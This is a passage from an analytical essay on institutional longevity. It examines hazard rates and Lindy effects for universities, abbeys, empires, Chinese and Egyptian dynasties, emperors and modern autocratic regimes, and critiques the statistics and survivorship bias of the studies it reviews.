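Universities have an even stronger reputation for permanence, largely because of a count by Clark Kerr, a former president of the University of California. In the 1982 edition of *The Uses of the University*, he wrote that about 85 Western institutions founded before 1520 still existed in recognizable form, and that about 70 of them were universities. The others included the Catholic Church, a few parliaments and several Swiss cantons. An earlier version appeared in 1980 in *Three Thousand Futures*, a report by a Carnegie council that Kerr chaired. It used 1530 as the cutoff and counted 66 institutions, 62 of them universities.

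The numbers have kept changing as people repeat them. Higher Education Strategy Associates' *Uniquely Universal* credits Kerr with a count of 75 institutions, of which 60 are universities. Wake Forest University's *History Lesson*, a set of slides, gives 67 out of 74 without mentioning him.

These totals all depend on what counts as an institution. In Rost and colleagues' data, the Swiss abbeys of Disentis and Engelberg date from about 750 and 1100 and have never closed for good. They are as old and as recognizable as any university, but they are missing from Kerr's list as people usually quote it. Many parish churches would also qualify, and adding a few thousand of them would make universities a tiny minority of the survivors without changing how durable universities are.

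The count also omits universities that closed. *University foundations in Europe, 1400-1800* (Hotson, 2017) provides some of the missing numbers. Around 50 universities had opened in Europe by 1400, but only 32 were still active that year, so more than a third of the earliest ones had already failed. Another 34 opened in the fifteenth century and 28 in the first half of the sixteenth. If foundings were evenly spread and none closed after 1400, about 77 universities existed in 1520.

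If 70 of those 77 survived to Kerr's day, their average hazard rate was about 0.02% a year, roughly a ninth of the abbeys' rate. Such a low rate is hard to believe, because Hotson reports that governments suppressed more than 50 universities between 1793 and 1811, first in France and then across Napoleonic Europe. Europe had only 143 active universities in 1790. If the old ones closed as often as the rest, and none reopened, at most 50 of the 77 would have survived that period.

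The likely explanation is that Kerr's total includes universities that closed and later reopened. The University of Paris, for example, disappeared in the French Revolution and became a university again only in 1896. Rost and colleagues would have counted it as two institutions.

*When the End Comes to Higher Education Institutions, 1890-2019* (Sapiro, 2019) lists American colleges and universities that lost their independent existence. It leaves out simple transformations, such as a teacher-training school that becomes a college. The list is partial, and it can't be used by itself to calculate a failure rate because it doesn't include the institutions that survived.

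### Survival under the same name

Even an institution that never closed may have kept little of its original character. Anderson and colleagues argue that struggling congregations revive only if they are willing to change their identity as the community around them changes. Conflicts in which members left had occurred in 44% of the congregations that closed and 26% of those still active. If the argument is right, the oldest congregations may be the ones that changed the most, but the researchers inferred the role of adaptability and did not measure it directly.

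The Benedictines seem to be a counterexample, but if every abbey that gives up the written rule of St Benedict leaves the sample, the abbeys that remain will all have kept it. Rost and colleagues say that the basic offices of an abbey have barely changed since the first millennium, and that the monks always returned to the rule after periods of luxury. But some abbeys never returned. Ellwangen, which dated from 764, became a collegiate church in 1460, and its clergy no longer lived as monks and could own private property. It lasted in that form until 1802, but they count it as having ended in 1460.

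The surviving abbeys lost power. Many had been large landlords, and some had ruled territories of their own. The Abbey of St Gall insisted on keeping its special constitutional position, and the authorities closed it in 1805. The Bavarian abbeys that later reopened were religious communities without their old authority over the surrounding land.

The Catholic Church has gone through both kinds of change. The popes ruled a large part of central Italy for about eleven centuries and lost it in 1870. In 1864, Pius IX condemned the idea that everyone is free to choose a religion, and in 1965 the Second Vatican Council declared religious freedom a right. Catholic theologians disagree about whether this reversed the Church's teaching or developed it. A dataset of institutions would record no ending in 1870 or 1965, but someone studying lock-in would want to know whether the Church's goals and powers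 had lasted along with its name.

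## Empires, states and dynasties

Researchers have collected the end dates of hundreds of empires and states, but the main studies disagree about whether the risk of ending depends on age. Two studies of empires found a constant hazard rate. A larger study of states found a hazard rate that rises for about two centuries and then levels off. The disagreement probably has more to do with which short-lived states each study includes than with their statistical methods.

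### Two studies that found a constant hazard rate

*The Life-Spans of Empires* (Arbesman, 2011) analyzed 41 ancient empires from 3000 BC to AD 600, using dates that the political scientist Rein Taagepera compiled in the 1970s. Their lifespans fit an exponential distribution, with a mean of 220 years according to Discover's *The fall of empires as an exponential distribution*. This implies a hazard rate of about 0.45% a year, regardless of the empire's age.

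Ciliberti (2025), in *On the Life Cycle of Empires*, repeated the analysis with 168 empires from a database that economists had built to study trade. They lasted 298 years on average, with a median of 210 and a standard deviation of 310. These figures are close to those of an exponential distribution with the same mean, which would have a median of 207 years and a standard deviation of 298. The mean is 78 years higher than Arbesman's. Chance could only just explain the difference with samples of this size, but the two lists also cover different periods and define empires differently.

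A Lindy effect would show up most clearly among the longest-lived empires, so they are a harder test of a constant hazard rate. At a constant rate of 1/298 per year, about six of the 168 empires should last more than 1,000 years, and the longest should last about 1,700.

| Rank | Predicted lifespan, on average | Recorded lifespan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,700 years | About 2,000 years |
| 2 | 1,400 years | About 2,000 years |
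| 3 | 1,250 years | Just over 1,000 years |
| 4 | 1,150 years | Just over 1,000 years |
| 5 | 1,080 years | Just over 1,000 years |

The two longest-lived states in the sample are the Pandyan dynasty of south India and Elam, in what is now Iran. If the hazard rate were constant, only about 2% of samples this size would contain two lifespans of 2,000 years or more. But it is doubtful that either was a single continuous state. The Pandyas lost power to rivals for centuries at a time, and Elam had a series of dynasties. Without these two states, the mean lifespan falls to 277 years.

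The next three are Rome, Byzantium and the Republic of Venice. Elsewhere in the paper, Ciliberti describes Rome and Byzantium as a single entry, which would leave four empires that lasted more than 1,000 years, and the combined one would be much longer. Either count is far below what a strong Lindy effect would produce. Under a shifted Pareto curve with exponent 1 and the same median of 210 years, about 29 of the 168 empires would last more than 1,000 years. Some of the empires began too recently to have lasted that long, but that could not plausibly reduce 29 to five.

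Ciliberti also ran a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the recorded survival curve and the theoretical one. It gave a p-value of 0.71, meaning that random samples from the theoretical curve would show a gap at least this large 71% of the time. But the standard test assumes the researcher chose the theoretical curve in advance, whereas Ciliberti took its mean from the same 168 lifespans, which made a close fit more likely. A corrected test would give a p-value of roughly 0.4 to 0.5, which is still no reason to reject a constant hazard rate.

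It also isn't a reason to rule out every alternative, as Ciliberti acknowledges in a footnote. A sample of 168 empires can't distinguish a constant hazard rate from one that rises or falls by several per cent each time age doubles, though it can rule out a steep rise or fall that continues throughout an empire's life.

Centuries of experience don't make an empire safer, which Ciliberti explains by the Red Queen effect, an idea from evolutionary biology. An empire competes with neighbours that are also learning and building up their armies, so it may grow stronger without gaining on them. Selection could also be hiding slow ageing in individual empires.

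### Decline before the end

Ciliberti also measured how empires changed in size by counting the modern countries whose territory each covered. Empires that lasted less than three centuries typically grew to about one and a half times their starting size and stayed that size until they ended. Those that lasted longer shrank over roughly the last fifth of their lives, but were still large at the end.

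The average curve can't be used to tell when an old empire is in danger. To average empires with very different lifespans, Ciliberti placed each one on a scale from 0 at its founding to 1 at its end, so the last fifth of an empire's life can be identified only after the empire has ended. An empire that is losing territory in its fourth century could be near its end or could recover, and the average curve doesn't show how often each happens.

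He infers that large empires usually fall to rare outside shocks, such as a massive invasion or a climate crisis. His evidence is indirect. A growth model that leaves out such shocks fits the size of short-lived empires well, so he concludes that the shocks must come more than a few centuries apart.

### A study that found ageing

Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023), in *The vulnerability of aging states*, reached a different result with more data. They analysed 324 premodern states from the Mortality of States (MOROS) dataset and checked the result against 291 polities from Seshat, a databank of past societies. In both datasets, a state's risk of ending rose over about its first 200 years and then stayed roughly constant.

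They compared several survival curves using the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. A "saturating risk" model, in which very few young states end and the hazard rate climbs to a plateau, scored best. A constant hazard rate predicted too many early endings. *A Bayesian Approach to Survivorship Bias in Historical Data Analysis* (Wand, 2024) describes lifespans of around 200 years as the most common in both datasets, whereas a constant hazard rate would make the shortest lifespans the most common.

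This is the opposite of a Lindy effect for the first two centuries, and after that age makes no difference. Suppose the hazard rate climbs steadily from zero at founding to 0.85% a year at age 200 and then stays there. The median remaining life is then 181 years for a new state, 107 for a century-old one and 82 for any state older than 200. Because it never falls below 82 years, a few states can still last for a very long time. A person's risk of dying rises much faster, doubling about every six or seven years according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023).

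If the rise in the hazard rate is real, it is strong evidence that individual states become more fragile, because selection can only lower a group's hazard rate. Scheffer and colleagues suggest possible causes, including environmental damage, growing inequality, increasing complexity and institutions that enrich an elite at everyone else's expense. They did not test these causes against one another, and a curve of lifespans could not distinguish between them.

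One of the researchers, the archaeologist Timothy Kohler, argues that droughts and other disasters are often only triggers, and that their effect depends on the condition of the society they hit. This is compatible with Ciliberti's view that outside shocks finish off empires, but the two differ over whether an old state is less able to withstand the same shock than a young one.

Archaeology provides some independent evidence for declining resilience. Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024) describes the Pueblo societies of what is now the southwestern United States, which went through crises around AD 700, 890, 1145 and 1285. Each recovery was slower than the last, as one would expect if the societies were becoming less resilient. The crises were about two centuries apart on average, but that average is based on only three intervals, of 190, 255 and 140 years. Pueblo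 communities also survived all four crises and still exist, so the dates don't show how long a state lasts.

### Could the smaller studies have missed the rise?

The simplest explanation for the disagreement is that Arbesman had too few empires to detect ageing. The table below shows how many states would end within 50 years of their founding under three invented hazard curves, each with a mean lifespan of about 206 years.

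| Hazard rate over the first 200 years | Of 41 states | Of 168 states | Of 324 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant at 0.49% | 9 | 36 | 70 |
| Rises from 0.3% to 0.6% | 6 | 26 | 50 |
| Rises from 0 to 0.85% | 2 | 9 | 17 |

With 41 empires, chance typically moves the count by two or three, so Arbesman could easily have missed a hazard rate that only doubled. Ciliberti would have had a fair chance of noticing it. But the saturating-risk model is closer to the bottom row, since hardly any young states end in it, and a rise that steep should have been visible even among 41 empires. So sample size can't be the whole explanation. Either empires differ from other states, or the lists differ in how many short-lived cases they include.

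Ciliberti's shortest-lived empires suggest that the lists differ. He names four that lasted only a few years: Queen Zenobia's Palmyrene kingdom, the First Mexican Empire, the Korean Empire and the Third Reich. The last three date from the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, when no empire could disappear without leaving a record. The sample that Scheffer and colleagues used stops at 1800, so it excludes them.

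### States that left no record

Wand tested whether missing states could produce the whole rise. He assumed that every state has the same constant hazard rate, λₛ, and that a state which lasted t years gets into the dataset with probability 1 − exp(−λₚt). Very short-lived states are then almost always missing and very long-lived ones almost never are. The recorded lifespans follow the product of the two curves:

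f(t) ∝ exp(−λₛt) × (1 − exp(−λₚt))

Suppose the true hazard rate is 0.5% a year and λₚ is 1%.

| Age | Chance that a state ending at this age is in the data | True yearly hazard | Apparent yearly hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.5% | 0.07% |
| 50 | 39% | 0.5% | 0.25% |
| 100 | 63% | 0.5% | 0.36% |
| 200 | 86% | 0.5% | 0.45% |
| 300 | 95% | 0.5% | 0.48% |

Scheffer and colleagues found that the apparent hazard rate for states climbs steeply for about two centuries and then levels off. This pattern appears even though states do not age.

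Wand fitted this model to both datasets. On MOROS, its AIC was only about 1.1 higher (worse) than that of the saturating-risk (ageing) model. Both models have the same number of parameters, so the data are about 1.7 times as likely under ageing as under missing records, a negligible difference. On Seshat, the ageing model did somewhat better, but Wand still considers his own model a reasonable fit. He presents the result as a warning about the data, not a refutation of Scheffer and colleagues, who had themselves acknowledged a bias against poorly documented states.

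He gives three reasons why short-lived states might be missing. They leave fewer remains for archaeologists to find. Historians may class them as revolts or interludes, as with the eleven-year Commonwealth of England. And researchers mostly sampled Seshat at 100-year intervals, so a state that rose and fell between two sampling dates appears only if someone deliberately added it.

The sampling interval can't explain the whole rise in the hazard rate, though. A state that lasted 40 years has a 40% chance of spanning a sampling date, but a state that lasted at least 100 years always spans one. Sampling would therefore make the hazard rate appear to rise for only one century. For missing records to explain the second century of the rise, the data must also omit many states that lasted more than a hundred years. In the example above, more than a third of the states that ended at age 100 are missing.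 That is believable for poorly documented parts of the ancient world, but less so for places with written chronicles.

A fairly simple test would be to ignore the first century of every state's life and check whether the hazard rate still rises between ages 100 and 200, using only regions where a state that old would almost certainly have been recorded. If the rate still rose, ageing would be the better explanation.

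### What counts as a state, and as its end

The rules for inclusion can also remove short-lived states. *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp, 2024) includes a state only if its institutions could function without relying on the ruler's charisma. A conqueror's realm that fell apart at his death would probably fail this test. The definition may be sensible, but it means a new realm often has to show some durability before it counts, which makes the early hazard rate look low.

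MOROS also omits some very long-lived polities. Kemp excluded 30 polities, including Elam, the Venetian Empire and the Papal States, because their dates were too uncertain or it was unclear whether they were states. Leaving out long-lived polities raises the apparent hazard rate at high ages, but only slightly. Dropping Elam and Venice from Ciliberti's list would raise the hazard rate after age 200 by about a tenth.

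Seshat is also not a fully independent check on MOROS, since Kemp used it as one of his main sources. Seshat includes cultural periods that archaeologists distinguish by changes in objects such as pottery. Kemp excluded these periods from MOROS unless they corresponded to a distinct state. If any were among the 291 Seshat polities, their lifespans partly reflect how finely archaeologists can divide the past, and few periods defined by pottery are as short as ten years.

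The datasets also differ in what they count as an ending. Ciliberti treats each Chinese dynasty as a separate empire. MOROS also counts changes of dynasty in China, as well as Rome's change from republic to empire, and records them in the same way as the destruction of a whole society. The date of a single ending can be uncertain by centuries. The end of the Byzantine Empire can be dated to 1204, when Crusaders captured and divided it, or to 1453, when the Ottomans took Constantinople. Where historians disagree, MOROS gives the earliest and latest credible dates.

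When a dataset counts a change of ruling house as the end of a state, a new dynasty that takes over a working army and tax system enters the data at age zero, although its institutions may be centuries old. If such states rarely fail early on, their low failure rate will appear to result from their youth rather than from the institutions they inherited.

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, the Cambridge research centre where Kemp developed MOROS, describes a stricter version in which a state ends only if it loses its independence for more than 25 years. There is also a separate list of 59 empires that each covered more than a million square kilometres. The centre advises researchers to run any analysis on all the versions. The list of large empires would be especially useful because it could show whether big empires lack the rise that Scheffer and colleagues found among states in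 general. If they lack it, both Ciliberti and Scheffer's team could be right.

### Chinese and Egyptian dynasties

China is a good place to check for missing records, because its official histories cover even regimes that lasted only a few years. *Collective Weibull behavior of social atoms* (Chen, Tseng and colleagues, 2012) fitted a Weibull distribution to the lifespans of 31 Chinese and 28 Egyptian dynasties. Its survival function is S(t) = exp(−Ctᵐ), where C sets the overall level of risk. The hazard rate falls with age if m is below 1, stays constant if m is 1, and rises if m is above 1.

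For China, m was 0.999, which implies an almost constant hazard rate. For Egypt it was 1.423, so the hazard rate rises by about a third each time a dynasty's age doubles. With so few dynasties, chance would typically shift these estimates by about 0.14 for China and 0.2 for Egypt. Chen and colleagues added random errors of 10% to the lifespans and got almost the same results, so uncertain dates are probably not a problem, but this test doesn't account for dynasties missing from the data.

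They also combined the two countries and concluded from the resulting value of 1.150 that dynasties age. They justified combining them with tests that found no significant difference in the means or variances. But failing to find a difference between two small samples doesn't show that they are alike, and the two values of m suggest that they aren't. Only Egypt, which has the patchier records, shows ageing, as Wand's explanation would predict. Two countries are too few to confirm this explanation, and Egyptian dynasties may really have aged.

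In *Bilinear effect in complex systems* (2010), Lam, Bellavia and colleagues claim that Chinese dynasties became safer once they had survived for 57 years. They plotted the dynasties' lifespans in rank order and found that the points fell along two straight lines. Successive lifespans were about 3.6 years apart below 57 years and about 22.2 years apart above it. They took this as a sign that survival strengthens a dynasty. They found the same break in a longer list of 74 regimes that included local powers.

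Even if the hazard rate is constant, endings become further apart as fewer dynasties remain, so the wider gaps don't show that the rate falls with age. For 31 dynasties with a mean lifespan of 98 years, the mean in Chen and colleagues' list, a constant hazard rate would produce average gaps of about 4.6 years among the 18 shortest lives and 24 years among the 13 longest. These are close to the gaps Lam and colleagues found.

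The hazard rate follows a more complicated pattern when calculated directly from Chen and colleagues' list. The last column counts the Han, Jin and Song as one dynasty each, whereas the list splits each into two.

| Age | Dynasties that ended | Yearly hazard | Yearly hazard with Han, Jin and Song combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–60 years | 18 | 1.4% | 1.5% |
| 60–200 years | 8 | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Over 200 years | 5 | 1.7% | 1.0% |

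No dynasty ended between the ages of 59 and 103, which is some sign that young dynasties were especially vulnerable. But if the hazard rate were constant, a gap this striking would appear in a list of 31 dynasties about one time in twelve. The increase in the hazard rate after 200 years is even less reliable. It is based on five dynasties, and much of it disappears if the Han and Song are each counted as one dynasty.

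Kemp mentions another study, which found that the lifespans of 22 Chinese dynasties follow a power law. This is the Pareto pattern and would mean a strong Lindy effect. The researchers suggested that dynasties behave like a sandpile, in which stress builds up until a slide of any size can occur. Chen and colleagues' list doesn't support a power law. A Pareto curve fitted to the 16 dynasties that lasted at least 55 years has an exponent of about 1 and predicts that about three of them would last more than 300 years, but the longest, the Qing, lasted 295.

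None of the three main studies shows that states become safer as they age. Arbesman and Ciliberti found that age makes no difference, and Scheffer and colleagues found that states grow more fragile over their first two centuries. The flat curves could still hide a Lindy effect among young states. If Ciliberti's list is also missing short-lived empires, the true hazard rate was above 0.34% in the early decades and fell towards that level as empires aged. The rate for a 300-year-old empire would be unaffected, because historians are unlikely to have missed many empires that lasted that long.

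## Rulers and modern autocratic regimes

A regime can outlive its ruler. The extremists who assassinated the Egyptian president Anwar Sadat in 1981 also hoped to bring down his government, but Hosni Mubarak, another officer from his inner circle, took over and the regime survived. In Iran in 1979, however, the monarchy fell along with the Shah, and clerics set up a regime with very different rules about who could govern.

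Geddes, Wright and Frantz, in *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*, define a regime by the formal and informal rules that determine which group its leaders come from and who can influence their decisions. They count Iran's monarchy from 1925 to 1979 as one regime, although two shahs ruled it. One dictatorship often replaces another, so an autocratic spell, an unbroken stretch of years without democracy, can include several regimes. Since the Second World War, autocratic leaders have lasted about seven years on average. The median regime lasted 14 years, and the median spell 23 or 28, depending on the dataset. Estimates of how long a dictatorship lasts can therefore differ by a factor of four, depending on what counts as its end.

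### Chinese emperors

Haywood's *Here today, gone tomorrow?* summarises his work with fellow statisticians Estate Khmaladze and Ray Brownrigg on the reigns of Chinese emperors from 221 BC to 1911. They found a constant hazard rate with a half-life of ten years, which means about a 7% hazard each year and a mean reign of about 14 years. The Chinese dynasties in the previous section lasted 98 years on average, or about seven reigns of that length.

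The longest reigns fit this pattern well. The sample in *A Survey of Tests for Exponentiality with Application to Historic Data* (Nikitin, 2018) contained 161 emperors. If reigns had a half-life of ten years, two or three of these emperors should have reigned for at least 60 years. Two Qing emperors did: Kangxi, who reigned for 61 years, and his grandson Qianlong, who abdicated after 60.

Khmaladze and his colleagues suggest that a ruler faces many threats but is well protected, so only an exceptionally strong threat ends a reign. If such threats are rare and independent, they arrive at a constant average rate. For example, an emperor who faces one plot a month, each with a 1 in 170 chance of succeeding, has a hazard rate of about 7% a year. The argument holds only if his protection neither improves nor weakens with experience.

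A constant total risk could also result from two opposite trends. Suppose an emperor's yearly risk of overthrow falls from 6% to 2% over twenty years as he removes his rivals, while his risk of natural death rises from 1% to 5%. The total is 7% at both times. If natural death played such a large part, emperors who took the throne at 50 should have had shorter reigns than those who took it at 20. Haywood reports that age at accession made no difference, which is evidence that natural death played a smaller part.

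Khmaladze and his colleagues also found constant hazard rates for 23 Spanish monarchs, 24 Russian tsars and 22 British kings and queens. These samples are too small to provide strong evidence. With 23 reigns, a hazard rate that rose or fell by a quarter each time the length of a reign doubled could easily go unnoticed.

The Khmaladze team's result for Rome is more doubtful. They tested 53 emperors from Nerva to Theodosius, and Nikitin found that some other tests reject a constant hazard rate for the same group. For a longer list of 76 emperors, five of his seven tests reject it. He suspects that their test is not sensitive enough. That may be part of the explanation, but one of the two tests that do not reject a constant rate is the most sensitive in his comparison to some kinds of departure from it.

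### Violent deaths of Roman emperors

In 2019, Joseph Saleh, an aerospace engineer, analysed Roman emperors as if they were machines that might break down. Georgia Tech (2020) reports that 62% of the 69 rulers from Augustus to Theodosius died violently. Saleh found that the risk was high at the start of a reign, fell, and later rose again. According to Live Science's *Roman Emperors Were More Likely Than Gladiators to Die Gruesome Deaths*, he compared the early deaths to failures caused by design flaws, because those emperors had quickly proved unfit to rule. He compared deaths after the twelfth year to failures from wear, because old enemies had regrouped and new ones had appeared.

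Ramos, Costa and colleagues (2020), in *Power laws in the Roman Empire*, give the formula for Saleh's survival curve, which implies the following risks.

| Year of reign | Chance of a violent death that year |
|---|---|
| 1st | 16% |
| 2nd | 9% |
| 5th | 6% |
| 10th | 4% |
| 15th | 14% |
| 20th | 4% |

The fall in risk over the first decade looks like a Lindy effect, but it would have badly misled an emperor in his twelfth year, because the risk then rose to a peak. This peak is less certain than the early fall because the part of the formula that produces it covers only 12% of the emperors, or eight or nine men.

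Saleh's curve also assumes that every emperor would eventually have died violently. Ramos and colleagues instead treated reigns without a violent end, such as the 40 years of Augustus, as censored. They also allowed for emperors who would never have died violently, about a quarter of the total. They still found that the risk fell for 13 years, then jumped and fell again. The hazard rate in their model can only fall, except at a few points where it can jump, so the model could not have shown a gradual rise even if there was one.

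Adding the Byzantine emperors brought the total to 175, and the best of the models tested then needed several jumps. The risk of violent death was also lower overall, and an estimated 40% of the emperors would never have faced a violent death. A jump after 13 years may therefore be peculiar to the earlier empire.

These studies measure only violent deaths, whereas Khmaladze and his colleagues measured how long reigns lasted, however they ended. This alone can make the results differ, because natural deaths add to the total risk and become more common as rulers age.

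### Modern leaders

Bienen and van de Walle (1989), in *Time and Power in Africa*, found a clearer Lindy effect among modern African leaders. The longer a leader had ruled, the lower the risk of losing power in the next period. Time in power was the best predictor of whether a leader would fall, and the characteristics of the leader or country made little difference.

Leaders may grow stronger by removing rivals and appointing loyal officers, or the pattern may be a selection effect. The traits in the study had little influence. This is evidence against selection on those traits, but not against selection on political skill, which is hard to measure.

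Leaders who have ruled for decades can still lose power in coups. Africa Center's *Term Limit Evasions and Coups in Africa* (2024) counts eight African countries that had coups after 2015. In five of them (Chad, Gabon, Guinea, Sudan and Zimbabwe), the leader had evaded term limits, and these five leaders had spent a median of 30 years in office. This is consistent with the earlier finding, because the list leaves out long-serving leaders who stayed in power. If Africa always had 15 long-serving leaders, each with only a 3% yearly risk of being removed in a coup, four or five would fall in a decade on average.

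### How long autocratic regimes last

Geddes and colleagues identified 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010 in countries with more than a million people. They recorded when each regime began and ended, and classified it mainly by who controlled policy, appointments and the security forces. In a military regime, other officers can restrain the ruler. In a personalist regime, one person, who may be an officer, has wide discretion. A ruling party or a royal family controls the other two main types.

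The median lifespan of 14 years implies a hazard rate of about 5% a year, if the rate is constant. As a rough check, the data cover 280 regimes and 4,587 years of autocratic rule, so the average rate would be 6.1% if every regime had ended by 2010. Some were still in power, so the true average is lower. If 55 of them were, for example, it would be 4.9%.

The rate varies greatly by type. Military regimes had a failure rate of about 13% a year and monarchies about 2%.

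| Group | Yearly hazard | Median life at that rate | Chance of lasting a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military regimes | 13% | 5 years | About 1 in a million |
| All autocratic regimes | 5% | 14 years | 0.6% |
| Monarchies | 2% | 34 years | 13% |

Military and personalist regimes together had a median life of eight years. The typical dominant-party regime lasted much longer, close to the 23 years of a typical autocratic spell. Dominant-party leaders lost power slightly more often than monarchs did, but their parties usually stayed in control.

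The best available estimates of a regime's chance of ending in a given year are therefore about 5% for autocracies in general and 2% for monarchies, the most durable type. The monarchy figure is less certain because autocratic monarchy ended in only eight countries after 1945. Allowing for chance alone, the true rate could be anywhere between about 1% and 4%. Many of the monarchies were also already old in 1946, so the figure may not apply to a newly founded one.

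All these rates depend on how much has to change before a regime counts as a new one. Djuve, Knutsen and Wig (2018), in *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution*, use a lower threshold than Geddes and colleagues. Their dataset covers more than 1,900 regimes of all kinds from 1789 to 2016. They divide the Iranian monarchy into three regimes, with breaks at the Anglo-Soviet invasion of 1941 and the coup of 1953. Where the two datasets overlap, Djuve and colleagues count 925 regimes, while Geddes and colleagues count 280 autocratic regimes and 207 periods of democracy. If the lower threshold shortened the lives of autocracies in proportion to the higher count, their hazard rate would be about 9% a year instead of 5%.

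### How regimes end

More than half of the regime breakdowns that Geddes and colleagues recorded led to another autocracy. Coups, uprisings, insurgencies and invasions ended more than 80% of the personalist regimes that fell and more than 60% of the dominant-party regimes. Military regimes more often ended through an election or a rule change made by insiders.

One likely reason for the difference is that personalist rulers fare worse after losing power. Of these rulers, 69% went into exile, were imprisoned or were killed by their opponents, compared with 37% of dominant-party leaders. A personalist ruler therefore has more reason to fight to stay in power than military officers, who can return to their barracks, or a dominant party, which can compete in the next election.

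In the longer record of Djuve and colleagues, coups are the most common way for a regime to end. Regimes were more likely to break down in poor countries, during slow economic growth, and when they mixed democratic and autocratic features. Mixed regimes may be less able than full autocracies to repress their opponents, and less able than full democracies to give them a way to compete for power.

Breakdowns also come in waves. About 20% of the world's regimes broke down in 1848, when revolutions spread across Europe, compared with 1% to 5% in most years between 1880 and the First World War. Djuve and colleagues estimate that breakdowns were unusually frequent from 1913 to 1995 and have been less frequent since. Most of the data behind the 5% estimate come from that turbulent period, so it may be too high for calmer times.

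An average failure rate can be badly wrong, as it was for communist regimes at the end of the Cold War. Geddes and colleagues count 16 countries under communist rule in 1988. Within a few years, five of these states had ceased to exist, Afghanistan had fallen to warlords and five others had become democracies. If each regime had faced a separate 5% yearly risk, about three would have ended in four years. These regimes shared a cause of failure, as did the monasteries that Henry VIII closed, and age did not protect the older ones.

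### Whether older regimes are safer

Djuve and colleagues describe young regimes as typically more fragile, in line with earlier research. Their models account for a regime's age, but their published tables omit its estimated effect. Even a clear fall in the hazard rate with age could be a selection effect, because some types of regime are much more fragile than others and collapse sooner. For example, if a group began with equal numbers of new military regimes and monarchies, with constant annual hazard rates of 13% and 2%, the average rate among surviving regimes would drop from 7.5% to 2.9% in twenty years.

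The failure rates that Geddes and colleagues give for each type are averages over all ages, so they can't show whether age itself helps a regime survive. Comparing young and old regimes within each type would also need to allow for regimes that change as they age, as when the head of a junta sidelines his fellow officers and rules alone. The project's website, *Autocratic Regime Data Set*, describes a later version of the data that records such changes.

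Cherif and Barley (2010), in *Cliophysics*, instead fitted a separate hazard curve to each of 48 African countries. They defined the end of a polity as a change in a country's score on a scale from full autocracy to full democracy. A polity may therefore end when a dictator allows opposition parties but stays in power, and it may survive a coup that replaces one harsh dictator with another.

In 22% of the countries, the risk started high, fell and then rose again, much like Saleh's curve for Roman emperors. Cherif and Barley suggest that a new polity faces unrest until it wins over or isolates its opponents, and that much later it loses legitimacy. The most common pattern, found in 56% of the countries, was a risk that rose and then fell. This resembles the liability of adolescence among organizations, and would mean that polities in most of these countries become safer after a dangerous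 middle period.

Neither pattern is reliable for a single country. Cherif and Barley give average durations based on 295 polities, and if all of them come from these 48 countries, each curve is based on about six polities. A curve flexible enough to rise, fall or do both can fit six cases closely by chance. Cherif and Barley described Libya as stable compared with Zimbabwe in a paper published in December 2010. Within a year, rebels had overthrown Muammar Gaddafi, who had ruled Libya since 1969, while Robert Mugabe stayed in power in Zimbabwe until 2017.

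### The oldest single-party regimes

The longest-lived single-party regimes have lasted little more than seventy years. At least five have passed seventy, and three of them are still in power.

| Regime | Start of party rule | End | Age reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea | 1948 | Still in power | At least 78 years |
| China | 1949 | Still in power | At least 77 years |
| Soviet Union | 1917 | 1991 | 74 years |
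| Vietnam (in the north at first) | 1954 | Still in power | At least 72 years |
| Mexico | 1929 | 2000 | 71 years |

Together, these five regimes have spent about 23 years beyond the age of 70, and two of them ended in that time. This gives a hazard rate of about 9% a year, but with only two endings, the true rate could be from about 1% to 30%. These cases are too few to show whether a single-party regime becomes more or less likely to end after age 70.

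The start dates are debatable too. The generals who won Mexico's revolution governed for over a decade before they founded the party in 1929, and counting those years would make theirs the oldest regime in the table. Liberia's True Whig Party held power even longer, from 1878 to 1980. But most Liberians could not vote for most of that time, and Geddes and colleagues would classify such a regime as an oligarchy if its elections were competitive.

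### Succession

Every regime that outlasts its first ruler has to replace him, and this can be dangerous even if the regime is otherwise secure. A ruler who names an heir gives ambitious officials someone else to rally around while he is still alive. If he names nobody, they may fight over his position when he dies.

Geddes and colleagues found that about 45% of leadership changes in autocracies since the Second World War ended the regime. That figure overstates the danger of succession because it includes leaders who fell as a result of the regime's collapse. The Shah, for example, lost his throne in a revolution against the monarchy, so his departure did not cause the monarchy to fall.

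Deaths from natural causes or accidents provide a better test, since their timing has little to do with the strength of the regime. In Bolivia, President René Barrientos died in 1969, and the head of the army soon seized power from his constitutional successor. Geddes and colleagues count this as a new regime because a junta of senior officers replaced an alliance of soldiers and civilian groups. Iran's clerical regime, by contrast, survived the death of its founder, Ruhollah Khomeini, in 1989 and kept the same basic rules under Ali Khamenei.

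Djuve and colleagues found that the natural death of a leader was the least common way for a regime to end. This suggests that rulers' deaths rarely bring down regimes by themselves, but calculating the chance that a regime falls when its ruler dies would also require knowing how many rulers died in office. A regime that falls to a coup two months after its ruler dies may also be counted as ended by the coup rather than by the death.

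The risk that a regime falls with its ruler appears to depend on whether it has an established way of choosing the next one. Monarchs lose power about twice as often as monarchies fall, so the royal family keeps control in around half of these cases. In personalist regimes, the two rates are similar because few such regimes survive the fall of the ruler they depend on. A family can sometimes keep such a regime going by passing power from one member to another, as the Duvaliers did in Haiti. The Africa Center treats Togo's regime, in which power passed from father to son, as a single regime.

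Ramos and colleagues found that Roman emperors who inherited the throne also lasted longer than those who came to power in other ways. Inheritance may have protected them by making their claim harder to dispute. But emperors were also more likely to inherit in peaceful times, when any ruler would have been safer, and the comparison does not separate the two explanations.

Even a small risk at each succession adds up over a long period. If 3% of rulers die in office each year and one death in ten ends the regime, succession adds 0.3 percentage points to the yearly hazard rate, which is minor for a regime with a total rate of 5%. But for a regime to have a 90% chance of lasting forever, its yearly hazards can sum to only about 0.1 over its entire future, and succession alone would reach that total in about 35 years.

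## Turning an age into a forecast

Someone forecasting how long a five-year-old regime will last can use its age alone or add what is known about other regimes. Four common methods use progressively more information. Laplace's rule of succession uses only the number of years the regime has survived. Gott's interval adds the assumption that the forecaster has not come across the regime at a special moment in its life. The Lindy estimate assumes that the lifespans of such regimes follow a Pareto curve. The fourth method fits a curve to a reference class (a group of comparable past cases) and is the only one that uses recorded lifespans.

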